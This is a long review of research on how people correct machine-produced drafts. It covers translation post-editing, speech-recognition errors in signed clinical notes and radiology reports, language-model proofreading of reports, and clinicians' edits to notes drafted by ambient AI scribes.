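A translator may leave a sentence unedited after reading and approving it, or may never have read it. In *A detailed investigation of Bias Errors in Post-editing of MT output*, Picinini and Ueffing (2017), at eBay, tried to distinguish these cases using only the pattern of edits. A statistical system had translated 713 segments of English product descriptions into Portuguese, and one translator had corrected the output. A second translator had then produced a carefully checked version, which served as the reference translation.

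Picinini and Ueffing looked for runs of segments that a translator may have skipped. For each segment, they calculated the edit distance between the draft and the corrected text. They plotted three rolling figures over the previous 30 segments: the average edit distance, the share of segments with no edits, and the share with edits below 4%. When a translator rushes to meet a deadline, the average edit distance dips and the two shares peak.

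The average dipped around segments 221 and 441. When the researchers read the segments, they found that only the second stretch lacked proper editing. The lines for unedited and barely edited segments also peaked there. A supervisor can therefore use the method to decide where to look, but somebody still has to read the text, since a run of good drafts also needs few edits. The method also won't detect a translator who skips one sentence in five throughout the day.

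Excluding the neglected segments, the translator left 270 machine errors in 14,986 words, or 18 per 1,000. The study's rule of thumb for a high-quality translation is no more than two per 1,000. In one surviving error, materials "of benefit to the bar", meaning lawyers, were translated as benefiting a place that serves drinks. In another, a "performance-conscious photographer" became a photographer who had not passed out. Segments with accepted errors had an edit rate of 21%, versus 26% for the rest, so edit rate is a weak guide to where the errors are. All of these results come from one translator and one answer key.

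### Changing what was already right

Missing errors is under-editing. Translators also over-edit, changing text that was already acceptable, and this raises the edit rate without correcting anything.

In *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?*, Fischer and Läubli (2020) examined how much editing is unrelated to machine translation. They gave ten in-house translators at an insurance company documents to correct and told them that a machine had translated everything, though professional translators had written half the segments. They asked the translators to fix spelling and grammar but not style.

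| German into | HTER, human segments | HTER, machine segments | Human segments edited | Machine segments edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.2% | 4.7% | 13% | 25% |
| French | 7.4% | 8.0% | 28% | 38% |
| Italian | 3.7% | 3.8% | 27% | 20% |

One translator complained that the machine had "overcorrected" a segment that a person had written. Some of the edits to human text were surely justified, because the participants marked about as many omissions there as in the machine's text. But the specialists changed 7.4% of their colleagues' French, so an HTER of 8.0% for the machine is weak evidence that they found its errors.

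How much people change a draft also depends on what they think the job is. Zouhar and colleagues measured the similarity between drafts and their edited versions on a scale where 1 means identical. Post-editors' versions of one neural system's output scored 0.80. Some of the later reviewers received the same system's raw output but were told to fix only true errors and ignore their own preferences, and their versions scored 0.92. These reviewers made more changes to an existing human translation, for which the score was 0.87. The post-editors and reviewers were different people, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap.

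Counting unnecessary edits requires someone to judge each change. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, did this for French machine translations of research abstracts about language technology. Four translators and linguists edited the translations, as did 16 experts in the field, who mostly corrected abstracts of their own papers. The counts below come from 24 machine drafts that both groups corrected.

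| | Subject experts | Translators and linguists |
|---|---|---|
| Error corrected | 255 | 194 |
| Error changed but still wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Error left alone | 68 | 131 |
| Correct text changed, still correct | 99 | 49 |
| Correct text changed into an error | 33 | 26 |

The experts corrected 72% of the errors and the translators 54%. About a third of the experts' changes and a quarter of the translators' were to text that was already correct. Of these changes to correct text, a quarter of the experts' and a third of the translators' introduced an error.

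The experts edited more than the translators and left fewer errors. Across all 337 texts in the study, the translators' HTER was 8.0% and the experts' was more than 10 points higher. In the 24 abstracts, the experts left 131 errors and the translators left 190. Minder and colleagues suggest that the translators edited less either because they are trained to make only necessary changes or because they lacked the knowledge to recognize wrong technical terms. The number of errors they left uncorrected favors the second explanation, although both may be true.

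### Highlighting likely errors

Reviewers may miss errors because nothing on the page draws attention to them, and software could help by marking doubtful passages. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *QE4PE* with 42 professional translators. Twenty-four of them corrected the same set of about 6,800 words of English medical abstracts and social media posts, which a neural system had translated into Italian or Dutch. Another six had corrected the texts beforehand to provide a reference, and the remaining 12 graded a sample of the results.

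The 24 translators worked under four conditions, with three people per condition in each language. The first group saw plain text. The second saw highlights on words that at least two of the three earlier translators had changed, which is about as good as highlighting can get. The third saw highlights generated by a model trained on human error annotations. The fourth saw highlights where the translation system's measured uncertainty was high.

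No kind of highlighting made translators consistently faster. A translator's earlier speed predicted their editing speed much better than highlighting did. Two-thirds of those given highlights edited the medical abstracts more slowly than they later edited text without highlights, some taking twice as long, while two-thirds edited the social media posts faster. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators look up highlighted medical terms but can fix highlighted awkward slang quickly.

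Highlights more than doubled the amount of text that the Italian translators changed, but the Dutch translators changed about a third less with highlights than without them. The table shows the share of text edited and the average number of major errors that graders found in each translator's version of the sample. The Italian draft had 55 major errors and the Dutch draft had 39.

| Highlights | Italian: text edited | Italian: major errors | Dutch: text edited | Dutch: major errors |
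|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 19 | 14% | 24 |
| Earlier translators' changes | 12% | 6 | 10% | 32 |
| Trained error detector | 16% | 28 | 9% | 30 |
| System's own uncertainty | 13% | 42 | 11% | 18 |

The amount of editing was a poor guide to the errors that remained. The Italian group without highlights changed the least text of all eight groups, yet its versions had fewer major errors than those of two groups that changed more than twice as much. Each group had only three people, so one careless translator could account for a group's poor result. The type of highlighting that appeared to work best in one language had the worst results in the other.

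Sarti and colleagues also tested whether highlights mark real problems or merely attract edits. They compared each set of highlights with the edits of translators who had not seen them. Those translators also changed the highlighted passages more often than the rest, so the highlights did mark real problems. For Dutch, however, edits matched the highlights clearly less well than they did among translators who had seen them, which suggests that those translators edited some words because they were highlighted.

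The strongest evidence for highlighting comes from 13 serious errors that the researchers planted in the drafts, such as swapped numbers and a wrong enzyme. Translators without highlights corrected 44% of them, and those with highlights corrected 60–63%. Highlights based on the system's uncertainty marked all 13 errors in both languages, but translators who saw them still left 40% uncorrected. One planted error removed the "no" from "no significant differences were found". Half of the translators without highlights restored it, compared with only a third of those who saw the uncertainty highlights.

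The highlights also can't explain all of the gain. Nobody in the plain-text group fixed one wrong acronym, while more than half of the second group did, even though their highlights didn't mark it. The second group may have been more careful. In another case, all the translators with plain text removed a planted addition, but only half of those whose error detector had missed it did. With six people per condition, this is at most a hint that reviewers check less carefully where nothing is highlighted.

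Most of the translators said the highlights hadn't influenced their choices or helped them find errors. Several found them distracting.

### Documents without a source on the screen

In translation, nearly every substantive edit concerns something the software could have got right, whereas many edited visit notes contain edits based on information the software didn't have. An edit rate (HTER) of 8% in translation therefore doesn't indicate what the edit rate of a well-checked note should be.

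Omissions should also be easier to catch in translation, because a missing clause makes the translation visibly shorter than the source sentence, but 16 of the 270 errors that eBay's translator accepted were omissions. A doctor checking a note from memory will probably miss a larger share of omissions.

The closest parallel in translation to a doctor reviewing a draft without a recording is editing without the original, although the doctor has the advantage of having been at the visit. In Koponen and Salmi's *On the correctness of machine translation* (2015), people corrected texts machine-translated from English without seeing the English. Zouhar and colleagues cite this experiment and an earlier one as evidence that such editing gives worse results than editing with the source. The doctor's advantage appears to be large, since the experts who corrected their own abstracts caught many errors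 that the translators missed with the same source text in front of them.

Other lessons don't depend on a source text and should carry over more easily. Reviewers edit so differently that it makes more sense to compare a doctor's edits with the same doctor's last month than with a colleague's. Before interpreting the edit rate for machine-written notes, hospitals could copy the insurance experiment and measure how much doctors change notes written by a human scribe. They could also plot the rolling share of unedited notes to find stretches of work worth rechecking. Anyone who adds warning highlights to drafts should first test them with planted errors, since translators' opinions of the highlights didn't match the effect on their work.

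## Speech recognition errors in signed notes and radiology reports

Doctors were correcting machine drafts of their own speech long before ambient AI scribes existed. In dictation, the doctor speaks the text of the note, and the software only has to transcribe it. If a recording survives, researchers can compare the note with it, much as they would compare a translation with its source text. Any word that differs is either an error or a deliberate change.

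Hospitals correct dictated notes in two ways. In back-end speech recognition, the doctor dictates into a telephone, software transcribes the recording, and a medical transcriptionist (a professional who types and corrects dictated records) edits the text before the doctor reviews and signs it. In front-end speech recognition, the doctor dictates straight into the patient's record and corrects the text without a transcriptionist. Zhou studied two health systems, in Massachusetts and Colorado, for *NLP to Improve Accuracy and Quality of Dictated Medical Documents*. By about 2019, both mainly used the front-end method.

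### What each reviewer removed

*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 back-end notes from those two systems, all dictated in 2016 by 144 physicians. A pharmacy or medical student wrote a reference transcript of each recording, playing it repeatedly at different speeds and checking unclear words against the patient's chart. Two annotators then marked the errors in the raw draft, the transcriptionist's version and the signed note. Two practicing physicians judged which errors were clinically significant, meaning they could plausibly change how a reader interprets the note and so affect treatment, billing or a lawsuit. The error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of words in the reference transcript.

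| | Raw draft | After the transcriptionist | Signed note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 8,161 | 461 | 328 |
| Error rate | 7.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Notes with any error | 96.3% | 58.1% | 42.4% |
| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |
| Clinically significant share of errors | 5.7% | 8.9% | 6.4% |
| Notes with a clinically significant error | 63.6% | 14.7% | 7.8% |

The transcriptionists removed 7,700 errors, or 94% of those in the drafts. The physicians then removed 133 of the remaining 461, or 29%. (Calculating from the rounded error rates, 0.4% and 0.3%, gives 25%.) These figures are net of any errors the reviewers introduced, so the true correction rates may be slightly higher.

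Physicians corrected 20 of the 41 clinically significant errors (49%) but only 113 of the other 420 (27%), perhaps because they read for medical meaning and overlook slips such as a missing "the". They corrected 59% of the errors in office notes, 19% in reports of operations and 16% in discharge summaries, though a few notes with many errors could account for much of that gap.

Counting these physicians' edits gives a different impression of their review than counting the notes with errors. They changed the style of 71 notes, added information to 59 (ungrounded edits) and deleted information from 37, but the number of notes with errors fell by only 34.

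When the transcriptionists couldn't make out a word, they typed a blank flanked by question marks ("??__??") for the physician to fill in. Sixteen signed notes (7.4%) still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. A reader could notice the marks without the recording or any memory of the patient, so they were an unintended test of whether anybody read the notes. Memory may not have helped much with subtler errors, because half of the notes went unsigned for more than 23 hours and one for 146 days.

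The counts are probably too low at every stage. On a subset of 33 notes, each annotator missed about 22% of the errors that the other marked. The student who wrote the reference transcript had access to the transcriptionist's version, and so may have missed some of the transcriptionist's mistakes. If a doctor said "left" but meant "right", that did not count as an error, because the note matched the recording.

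One vendor's software produced all 217 notes in 2016, so the 7.4% error rate shouldn't be used to estimate the rate for current software. The division of labor between reviewers is more likely to still hold. It suggests that hospitals that switched to front-end dictation gave up the reviewer who had made nearly all the corrections.

### Doctors who correct alone

Front-end errors are harder to count, because the doctor fixes many of them before anyone saves a draft. To count them, Zhou filmed 10 physicians as they produced fictional notes, some by dictation and some by typing. The physicians corrected 82 errors in the dictated notes and left 30. In the typed notes they corrected 678, mostly small typos, and left 57. The typed notes had eight times as many corrections but still contained more errors at the end, though that difference in remaining errors could be due to chance.

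The recognizer caused 63 of the errors in the dictated notes. The physicians corrected 37 of these, including every wrong medical term. The 26 they missed all involved non-medical words, such as pronouns, articles and negations. Yet when Zhou's team asked which errors were most common, eight of the 10 physicians mentioned names and six mentioned medications, so they seem to have remembered the errors they noticed.

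Some of the same researchers had earlier checked 100 notes that emergency physicians dictated at a teaching hospital in the first half of 2012, with no transcriptionist involved. They found 128 errors and judged 19 of them critical, meaning that they could affect patient care. Of the notes, 71% had at least one error and 15% had a critical one, about twice the share of signed notes with a clinically significant error in the 2018 study. The lack of a transcriptionist may not explain this difference, because the hospitals, types of note and definitions also differed, and the emergency notes averaged slightly fewer errors each, 1.3 versus 1.5.

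The evidence is also mixed on whether dictation produces more errors than typing. Hodgson, Magrabi and Coiera, cited by Zhou and colleagues, found 4.3 times as many errors in Australian emergency documents that clinicians dictated as in those they typed, but the 10 filmed physicians made fewer errors when dictating.

### Signed radiology reports

Radiologists have used speech recognition since the 1980s, and many departments have audited the results. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Voice Recognition System Report Accuracy*, a British audit template, attributes each error to both the software's failure to identify the word and the user's failure to spot the mistake.

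Leslie Quint of the University of Michigan checked 256 final reports on CT scans, mostly of patients with known or suspected cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists underestimate overlooked SR report errors* (2009), 59 of them, or 23%, contained a significant error. The error rate was only slightly lower for reports signed by both a trainee and a senior radiologist (18%) than for those signed by a senior radiologist alone (24%). Quint also surveyed the department's senior radiologists. Of the 88 who replied, 55 thought that no more than 10% of the department's reports contained errors that could confuse a reader. One radiologist then checked 100 of their own reports and found significant errors in 25.

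At a Toronto hospital, Sarah Basma and colleagues found a major error in 23% of 308 breast imaging reports made with speech recognition and in 4% of 307 that a transcriptionist had typed from dictation, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Speech recognition produces errors in breast reports*. In Cape Town, du Toit, Hattingh and Pitcher found errors of any kind in 25.6% of reports made with speech recognition and 9.3% of transcribed ones (*The accuracy of radiology speech recognition reports in a multilingual South African teaching hospital*, 2015). Radiologists there chose which method to use, so the reports may have differed in other ways. Four years later, the error rate with speech recognition was 24.3%. The hospital had upgraded its hardware but not the software, and experience alone had apparently done little to help the radiologists catch the software's mistakes.

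The largest audit is from the Mayo Clinic. In *Syntactic and Semantic Errors in Radiology Reports Associated With Speech Recognition Software*, Ringler, Goss and Bartholmai had transcriptionists proofread 213,977 reports that 147 radiologists had corrected and signed without help. The transcriptionists found errors in 9.7% of the reports and "material" errors in 1.9%.

| Signed documents | Number checked | What counted as a serious error | Share with a serious error |
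|---|---|---|---|
| CT reports, Michigan, 2006–08 | 256 | Could convey incorrect or confusing information | 23% |
| Breast imaging reports, Toronto, 2009–10 | 308 | Affected understanding of the report | 23% |
| Radiology reports, Cape Town, 2010 | 300 | Could confuse clinicians or affect treatment | 10% |
| Radiology reports, Cape Town, 2014 | 300 | Could confuse clinicians or affect treatment | 6% |
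| Radiology reports, Mayo Clinic, 2011–14 | 213,977 | Proofreader could not readily tell what the radiologist meant | 1.9% |
| Emergency notes, 2012 | 100 | Could affect patient care | 15% |
| Notes with a transcriptionist, 2016 | 217 | Could change how a reader interprets the note | 7.8% |

Much of the twelvefold range in this table comes from the third column. The Mayo proofreaders counted an error as material only if it left them unsure what the radiologist had meant. If the software drops the "no" from "no intracranial hemorrhage", the sentence is clear but means the opposite of what the radiologist dictated. A proofreader who has only the report would probably pass it, so the Mayo figure is best read as a minimum.

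Du Toit and colleagues describe their 25% figure from Cape Town as comparable to the results from Michigan and Toronto, but it covers all errors, while the other two cover only serious ones. The Cape Town figure for serious errors is 10%.

Report length also affects the chance of an error, since a longer report has more places for one to occur. In Toronto, 35% of breast MRI reports made with speech recognition had a major error, compared with 15% of mammography reports.

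### Which errors get through

A speech recognizer can only produce words in its dictionary, so its mistakes are what Zhou calls "real-word" errors, which a spelling checker accepts. Some make no sense in their sentence, such as "no facial Miami" for "no facial hypomimia" (a loss of facial expression). Others seem wrong only in the context of the whole document. For example, "She is on Lasix" is a normal sentence about a heart drug, but it is an error if the patient has bipolar disorder and the doctor said "lithium".

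| What the doctor said | What the software wrote |
|---|---|
| Inadequate evaluation to exclude neoplasia | Adequate evaluation to exclude neoplasia |
| The patient disagreed with this recommendation | The patient did agree with this recommendation |
| A 17-year-old female | A 70-year-old female |
| Rapamune 4 mg | Verapamil 4 mg |
| Oxycodone every four hours as needed for pain | Oxycodone every four hours for pain |

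These examples come from the 217 back-end notes. Neither the transcriptionist nor the physician corrected the oxycodone error, which was an omission. Missing words made up 35% of the errors in the raw drafts and 41% in the signed notes. Physicians removed nine of the 15 medication errors that the transcriptionists had left, but only two of the 12 wrong numbers and none of the 15 errors in physical examination findings. The counts are small, but a doctor can often tell from general knowledge that a drug is wrong, whereas recognizing a wrong temperature requires the recording, the chart or a good memory.

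*Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining of the report proofreading process* (Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues, 2020) tracked what senior radiologists at University Hospital Basel changed in 78,625 reports that trainees had dictated and already corrected. The seniors added or deleted an average of 4.1 words per report, about 3% of the final text's length. The four words they changed most were "left", "right", "one" and "none", each about once every nine to 14 reports. In German the last two are "eine" and "keine", which differ by one consonant, and swapping them reverses the finding.

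Only a list of the changed words shows this; Basel's average edit rate does not. The list covers only the mistakes that seniors caught, and it includes some changes that weren't corrections of mistakes, since "eine" is an ordinary German word for "a". Structured templates, which supply standard headings and normal findings, were associated with far fewer changes to the findings section, but these four words needed changing just as often.

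Proofreading a report right after dictating it may make errors easier to miss, because people tend to see what they have just said. Basma and colleagues mention a suggestion to wait between six and 24 hours. Waiting does little harm in radiology, since the radiologist can look at the image again, but a doctor checking a visit note would remember the visit less well.

More recent software still gets small words wrong. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a 2026 review of studies that mostly concern conversation, lists short words, numbers and drug names as common sources of error. In one of those studies, Google's and Amazon's recognizers got "mm-hm" (yes) and "uh-uh" (no) wrong more than 90% of the time. Software that transcribes conversations, unlike dictation software, can also attribute words to the wrong speaker. In *Accuracy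 of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, a language model did this with 2.2% of the words in 12 simulated visits.

### Harm and malpractice claims

One emergency physician dictated that a 25-year-old woman with an infected arm had missed her period, and the software transcribed "period" as a punctuation mark. She returned the next day with a worse infection and was prescribed an antibiotic that should not be used during pregnancy.

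Few such cases reach the courts. Topaz, Schaffer and colleagues (2018), in *Medical Malpractice Trends*, searched about 51,000 closed malpractice claims for speech recognition errors and found nine, or roughly one in 5,700, in which a wrong transcription had contributed to a patient's injury. The number of these cases was rising over time. This rate doesn't show how often the errors hurt people, because most injuries never lead to a claim, and a lawyer may not recognize a fluent but wrong sentence as a transcription error.

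### Software that proofreads reports

Language models can now read every signed report, which no hospital could pay people to do. The main difficulty is that serious errors are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 reports contain a serious error, and a program catches all 10 but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It raises 10 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so its precision (the share of alarms that are correct) is about 9%.

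Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework for Precise and Efficient Radiology Report*, describe many false alarms in a test on 1,000 real reports from an American hospital database. With a single prompt, OpenAI's o3 model flagged 192 reports, of which only 12 contained an error. The researchers then split the job into three steps. A small model removed headers and other clutter, o3 listed possible errors, and o3 rechecked each one against the full report. This reduced the number of flagged reports to 88 and found 14 errors, a precision of 16%. Reviewers read only the flagged reports, so the number of errors the software missed is unknown.

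Precision also depends on who decides what an error is. In *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025), two radiologists checked 200 reports that a specially trained model had flagged. Both saw an error in 99 of the reports, and at least one saw an error in 163. The model's precision was therefore about 50% if both radiologists had to agree and 82% if one was enough.

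Results were much better at a hospital in Kunming, China. For *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two senior radiologists read 95,582 of the hospital's reports from 2025. Junior radiologists had drafted the reports, by a method the researchers don't specify, and senior radiologists had reviewed them, but 4.6% still contained an error that a reader could find from the text alone. The language model Qwen3 found 99% of the faulty reports. Its precision was 90%, mainly because it wrongly flagged only about 1% of the good ones.

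Wang and colleagues also gave 300 of the faulty reports to three other radiologists, whose only task was to proofread them. The radiologists spent about a minute on each report, and they found and correctly classified 45%, 53% and 67% of the errors, compared with 96% for the model. They must have noticed somewhat more than that, because an error they found but mislabeled counted as a miss. The results suggest that some errors survive because they are hard to see, even for a specialist who is looking for them.

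Radiologists did better in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), finding about 80% of the errors, while the model DeepSeek-R1 found 83%. These reports came from a hospital's record of modifications, so somebody had already caught many of the errors. The errors in Kunming had got past a senior reviewer, which may be why they were harder to find.

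Other models have done worse. Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, planted 1,024 errors in reports and gave the models a plain prompt with no examples. GPT-4.1 detected 66.5% of the errors overall, but only 49% of the errors in MRI reports that put a finding in the wrong place. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and newer ones may well do better.

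If a report consistently describes the wrong side, the error can be detected only by checking the image or the patient. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a 2026 review, describes a test on 898 reports that a commercial program had flagged for confusing left and right. The program was correct about 36% of them. A language model judged 97.4% correctly from the text alone and 98.3% when it also had the image. The image presumably added so little because the program had flagged reports whose text already looked suspicious.

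*RadCLARE* (Pan, Lou and colleagues, 2025) describes proofreading software in daily use at a hospital in Wuhan. It checks each report on submission and shows the doctor a warning within seconds if it finds an error. In the year before the software was introduced, 4.19% of 571,264 finalized reports contained an error, usually a spelling mistake. In the following 16 months, 0.85% of 873,030 did. Wrong-side errors fell from 0.06% to 0.02%, although in a separate test the software had detected only 27 of 35 such errors, its lowest detection rate for any type of error.

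The drop is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The software presumably counted the errors, since nobody could have read 1.4 million reports by hand. If so, the before and after figures both omit errors it can't recognize, and doctors who fix whatever it flags will lower the count even if they have stopped proofreading for other errors.

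## How much clinicians change AI-drafted visit notes

Studies that logged doctors' edits to notes drafted by ambient AI scribes found that doctors typically left most of the text alone. The amount of editing varied widely, with a few doctors changing nothing and others replacing most of the draft. Unlike dictation, which records the doctor's own words, an ambient scribe uses a language model that determines the wording, order and level of detail, so a doctor may want to rewrite a note that contains no errors.

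### Typical edit rates

The most detailed figures come from the 2024 pilot at the University of California, Davis, where 31 volunteer physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes over two months. Taylor and colleagues report a median edit rate of 9.0% under the vendor's formula, which divides word-level edits by the words in the final note. At that rate, a 300-word note would have 27 edits. Edit rates for the middle half of the notes ranged from 2.5% to 21.9%, and 14.9% of all notes had no edits.

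Because of technical problems, the vendor supplied these figures for only 960 notes, or 12.7% of the total. That is enough for a reliable median if the other notes went missing at random, but there are no note-level figures for the pilot's dermatologist, obstetrician-gynecologist or endocrinologist. Family doctors and internists wrote 97% of the 960 notes, so the 9.0% figure mainly describes doctors in those two specialties who had volunteered to try the software.

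Doctors in Hawaii gave similar estimates. Harvey, Morita and colleagues, in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, asked users of Abridge's scribe how much editing 494 notes had needed. The doctors said they had to change less than a quarter of the text in 83.6% of the notes, including 21.1% that needed no changes, and more than half of the text in 7.9%.

Self-reports like these need some caution, because the same doctors seem to have overestimated how much time the scribe saved them. The share who said they spent at least eight hours a week on records outside clinic fell from 32% to 8%. But among the heaviest users, after-hours work recorded in system logs fell by less than four minutes a day, a change that could be due to chance.

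Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026), in *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, studied 1,868 physicians in a six-hospital academic network that introduced Abridge's AI scribe between May 2024 and November 2025. Physicians accepted about 80–90% of the scribe's text without changing it, and 83% on average.

This figure and the Davis figure measure different things, although they look nearly the same. Aslim and colleagues count how much of the machine's text remained in the final note, so text that the doctor added doesn't affect their result. The Davis formula counts every added word as an edit.

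The two measures can give very different results for the same edits. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, 20 emergency doctors used an AI scribe for 248 notes. The typical draft had 168 words, and doctors added a median of 50 words and deleted a median of zero. Across all the notes, they deleted 2,274 of the 44,589 drafted words and added 18,140. They accepted 95% of the text by the measure Aslim and colleagues used, but changed between 34% and 38% of the notes' words by the Davis formula. The second figure is a range because the study's word totals don't quite add up.

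### Drafts that doctors discard

Most edit rates cover only the drafts that doctors kept. The acceptance rate in the six-hospital network is one of these, and Aslim and colleagues report that physicians there kept the AI draft in only 29% of sessions.

The true use rate may be higher, because the average seems to include months in which a physician didn't use the scribe. Physicians used it in 71% of the months studied. If the remaining months counted as zeros, physicians kept about 41% of drafts in the months they used the scribe. Even then, the 83% acceptance rate would apply to fewer than half of the drafts, and about a third of the scribe's text would have reached the record unchanged.

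Doctors can also reject part of a draft. At the University of California, Irvine, the scribe drafts up to four sections: the history of the present illness, the physical examination, the results, and the assessment and plan, which gives the diagnosis and next steps. Clinicians choose which sections to put into the note. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, began with 98,311 drafted sections from Irvine and excluded 35,500 because the final text was empty or the clinician's specialty was unknown. They don't say how many were excluded for each reason, but some of the empty sections were probably drafts that a clinician had rejected outright.

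Jinoos Yazdany, who spoke at the same National Academies workshop as Lee, never uses the AI scribe's assessment and plan, because writing that section is part of how Yazdany thinks through a case. Yazdany showed two examples for patients with lupus. The one written without a scribe discussed whether a facial swelling fitted a particular diagnosis and explained why reducing steroids came first. The scribe's was a list of drugs to continue, increase or decrease.

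### Differences between doctors

Edit rates seem to depend more on the doctor than on anything else these studies measured. At Davis, physicians' average edit rates ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Some of the extremes may come from physicians with few notes, since the number of notes per physician ranged from 10 to 809.

In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar spread at Irvine in 71,173 AI-drafted sections from 241 clinicians. They used a dictionary that pairs everyday health terms with their clinical equivalents to count both kinds of term in each draft and final version, but didn't calculate an edit rate. They then used a clustering algorithm to sort the 207 clinicians with more than 10 sections into three groups.

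| Group | Clinicians | Average change in everyday terms | Sections with no change in terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate editors | 175 (84.5%) | −16.5 | 5.5% |
| High-intensity editors | 28 (13.5%) | −133.2 | 1.7% |
| Minimal editors | 4 (1.9%) | about 0 | 100% |

The average draft of a whole note contained about 108 everyday terms. Clinicians who removed 133 on average must have had unusually long drafts and deleted most of the text. At the other extreme, four clinicians left the terms unchanged in every section. A few of those sections may have had small edits that didn't involve a term in the dictionary, but the dictionary has more than 71,000 entries, including words as common as "doctor" and "medication", so most rewriting would have changed at least one listed term.

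Most clinicians edited moderately, while a small minority either rewrote nearly everything or accepted nearly everything. A hospital that looked only at its average amount of editing would miss both extremes. The researchers set the algorithm to find three groups, so the number three has no special meaning.

### Differences between specialties

Specialty has a weaker and less consistent effect. In the Davis figures, the median edit rate was 8.3% in family medicine and 9.5% in internal medicine, but 34.4% in ear, nose and throat medicine. The last figure comes from only 21 notes by at most three doctors, so it may reflect those doctors' habits more than their specialty.

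These specialists had the highest edit rate in the pilot, but they also rated their drafts the highest. They assessed 26 drafts for errors and gave every one a perfect score. These may not be the same drafts as the 21 with edit rates, but errors seem unlikely to explain why the specialists changed a third of the text.

At Irvine, surgeons removed a median of 13 everyday terms per section, primary care clinicians 10 and other medical specialists 7. Cho and colleagues found that these differences could be due to chance and suggested that they depend mostly on which sections each specialty uses.

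In the six-hospital network, specialty affected physicians' use of the scribe more clearly than it affected how much they edited. Primary care physicians produced an average of 56 scribed notes a month, and other physicians produced 18. Primary care physicians also kept drafts more often (41% versus 24%), but they accepted only slightly more of the text (86% versus 80%). Physicians whose work suits the scribe poorly may stop using it, which would keep their heavy edits out of the average.

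### Differences between sections of the note

Which section clinicians edit most depends on how one counts. The table gives Cho and colleagues' averages for each section.

| Section | Everyday terms deleted | Share of the draft's everyday terms deleted | Clinical terms added |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of present illness | 18.8 | 43.5% | 5.0 |
| Assessment and plan | 13.2 | 34.7% | 9.2 |
| Results | 5.3 | 73.1% | 1.6 |
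| Physical examination | 3.4 | 59.4% | 2.2 |

Clinicians deleted the most terms from the history, which covers most of the conversation because it retells the patient's story. They deleted a larger share of the terms in the results than in any other section, probably because the record system already holds laboratory values and a summary of what someone said about them adds little. They added the most clinical terms to the assessment and plan. An earlier analysis by the same Irvine group, which Guo and colleagues summarize in their interview study, found that editing was heaviest in the assessment and plan.

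These patterns make sense given what the software can record. Patients tell their history aloud, so the software usually has too much material for that section. Doctors may not say the reasoning behind a diagnosis aloud, in which case they have to add it afterwards.

### What the edits change

Clinicians at Irvine mostly removed whole sentences and wrote new ones. In the 62,811 sections that Zhou and colleagues kept, clinicians dropped 216,199 sentences, added 165,939 and reworded 52,542, or about four dropped and three added for each one reworded. However, the method counts a heavily rewritten sentence as one dropped and one added.

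Translating the patient's everyday language into medical terms accounts for little of the editing. In 5.8% of sections, Cho and colleagues found that at least one everyday term had disappeared and its clinical equivalent had appeared, such as "high blood pressure" becoming "hypertension". These swaps made up only about 1% of the everyday terms that clinicians deleted. Clinicians were mainly shortening the notes, and they cut clinical terms by 29% and everyday terms by 28%.

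Even after this trimming, notes are longer than they were before clinicians used AI scribes. The average progress note grew by about 5% at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), according to Yazdany's talk, and by 7% among the heaviest users in Hawaii.

Guo and colleagues had people read 713 edit units to find out what the edits were about. The units came from 200 edited notes by 73 Irvine clinicians in 33 specialties, who used scribes from two vendors. One unit could receive several labels, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

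| What the edit concerned | Share of edit units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% | Deleted "EEG not done" |
| Symptoms | 30.3% | "Cramping" became "cramping at night" |
| Medication | 27.3% | "Keppra one pump" became "Keppra 500 mg" |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% | "Epilepsy" became "refractory focal epilepsy" |
| Past medical history | 18.9% | Added an earlier visit to a kidney specialist |
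| Social circumstances | 17.8% | Added "lives with spouse" |
| Name, age or other identifiers | 8.8% | Corrected a misspelled name |
| Everyday versus technical wording | 7.2% | "Pain" became "myalgia" |
| Abbreviations | 4.5% | "Right arm" became "R arm" |
| Certainty | 4.1% | "Due to" became "likely due to" |
| Courtesy and empathy | 3.1% | Added that it was a pleasure to see the patient |

The labels record the topic of each edit but not the reason for it, so they can't show whether most edits correct clinical facts. The medication label, for example, covers both a corrected dose and a change to a more standard name for the same drug. The researchers had no recordings and didn't check whether the draft or the clinician was right, so the 27.3% can't be used as a rate of medication errors.

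The 11 labels also omit shortening and reorganizing, two of the most common kinds of editing. Guo and colleagues do describe clinicians turning paragraphs into bullet points, moving surgical history under its own heading and deleting repetition. But if a clinician deleted a sentence about a blood test because it was redundant, the edit could count as a change to "tests, procedures and orders". Style therefore probably accounts for more of the editing than the bottom four rows suggest.

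Some of the clearest substantive edits changed the facts recorded in the note. One clinician changed a hospitalization to an emergency department visit. Another replaced a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of muscle and skin, with a suspected drug reaction after a blood test for muscle inflammation came back negative. If the test result arrived after the visit, the second edit relied on information that wasn't available during the visit.

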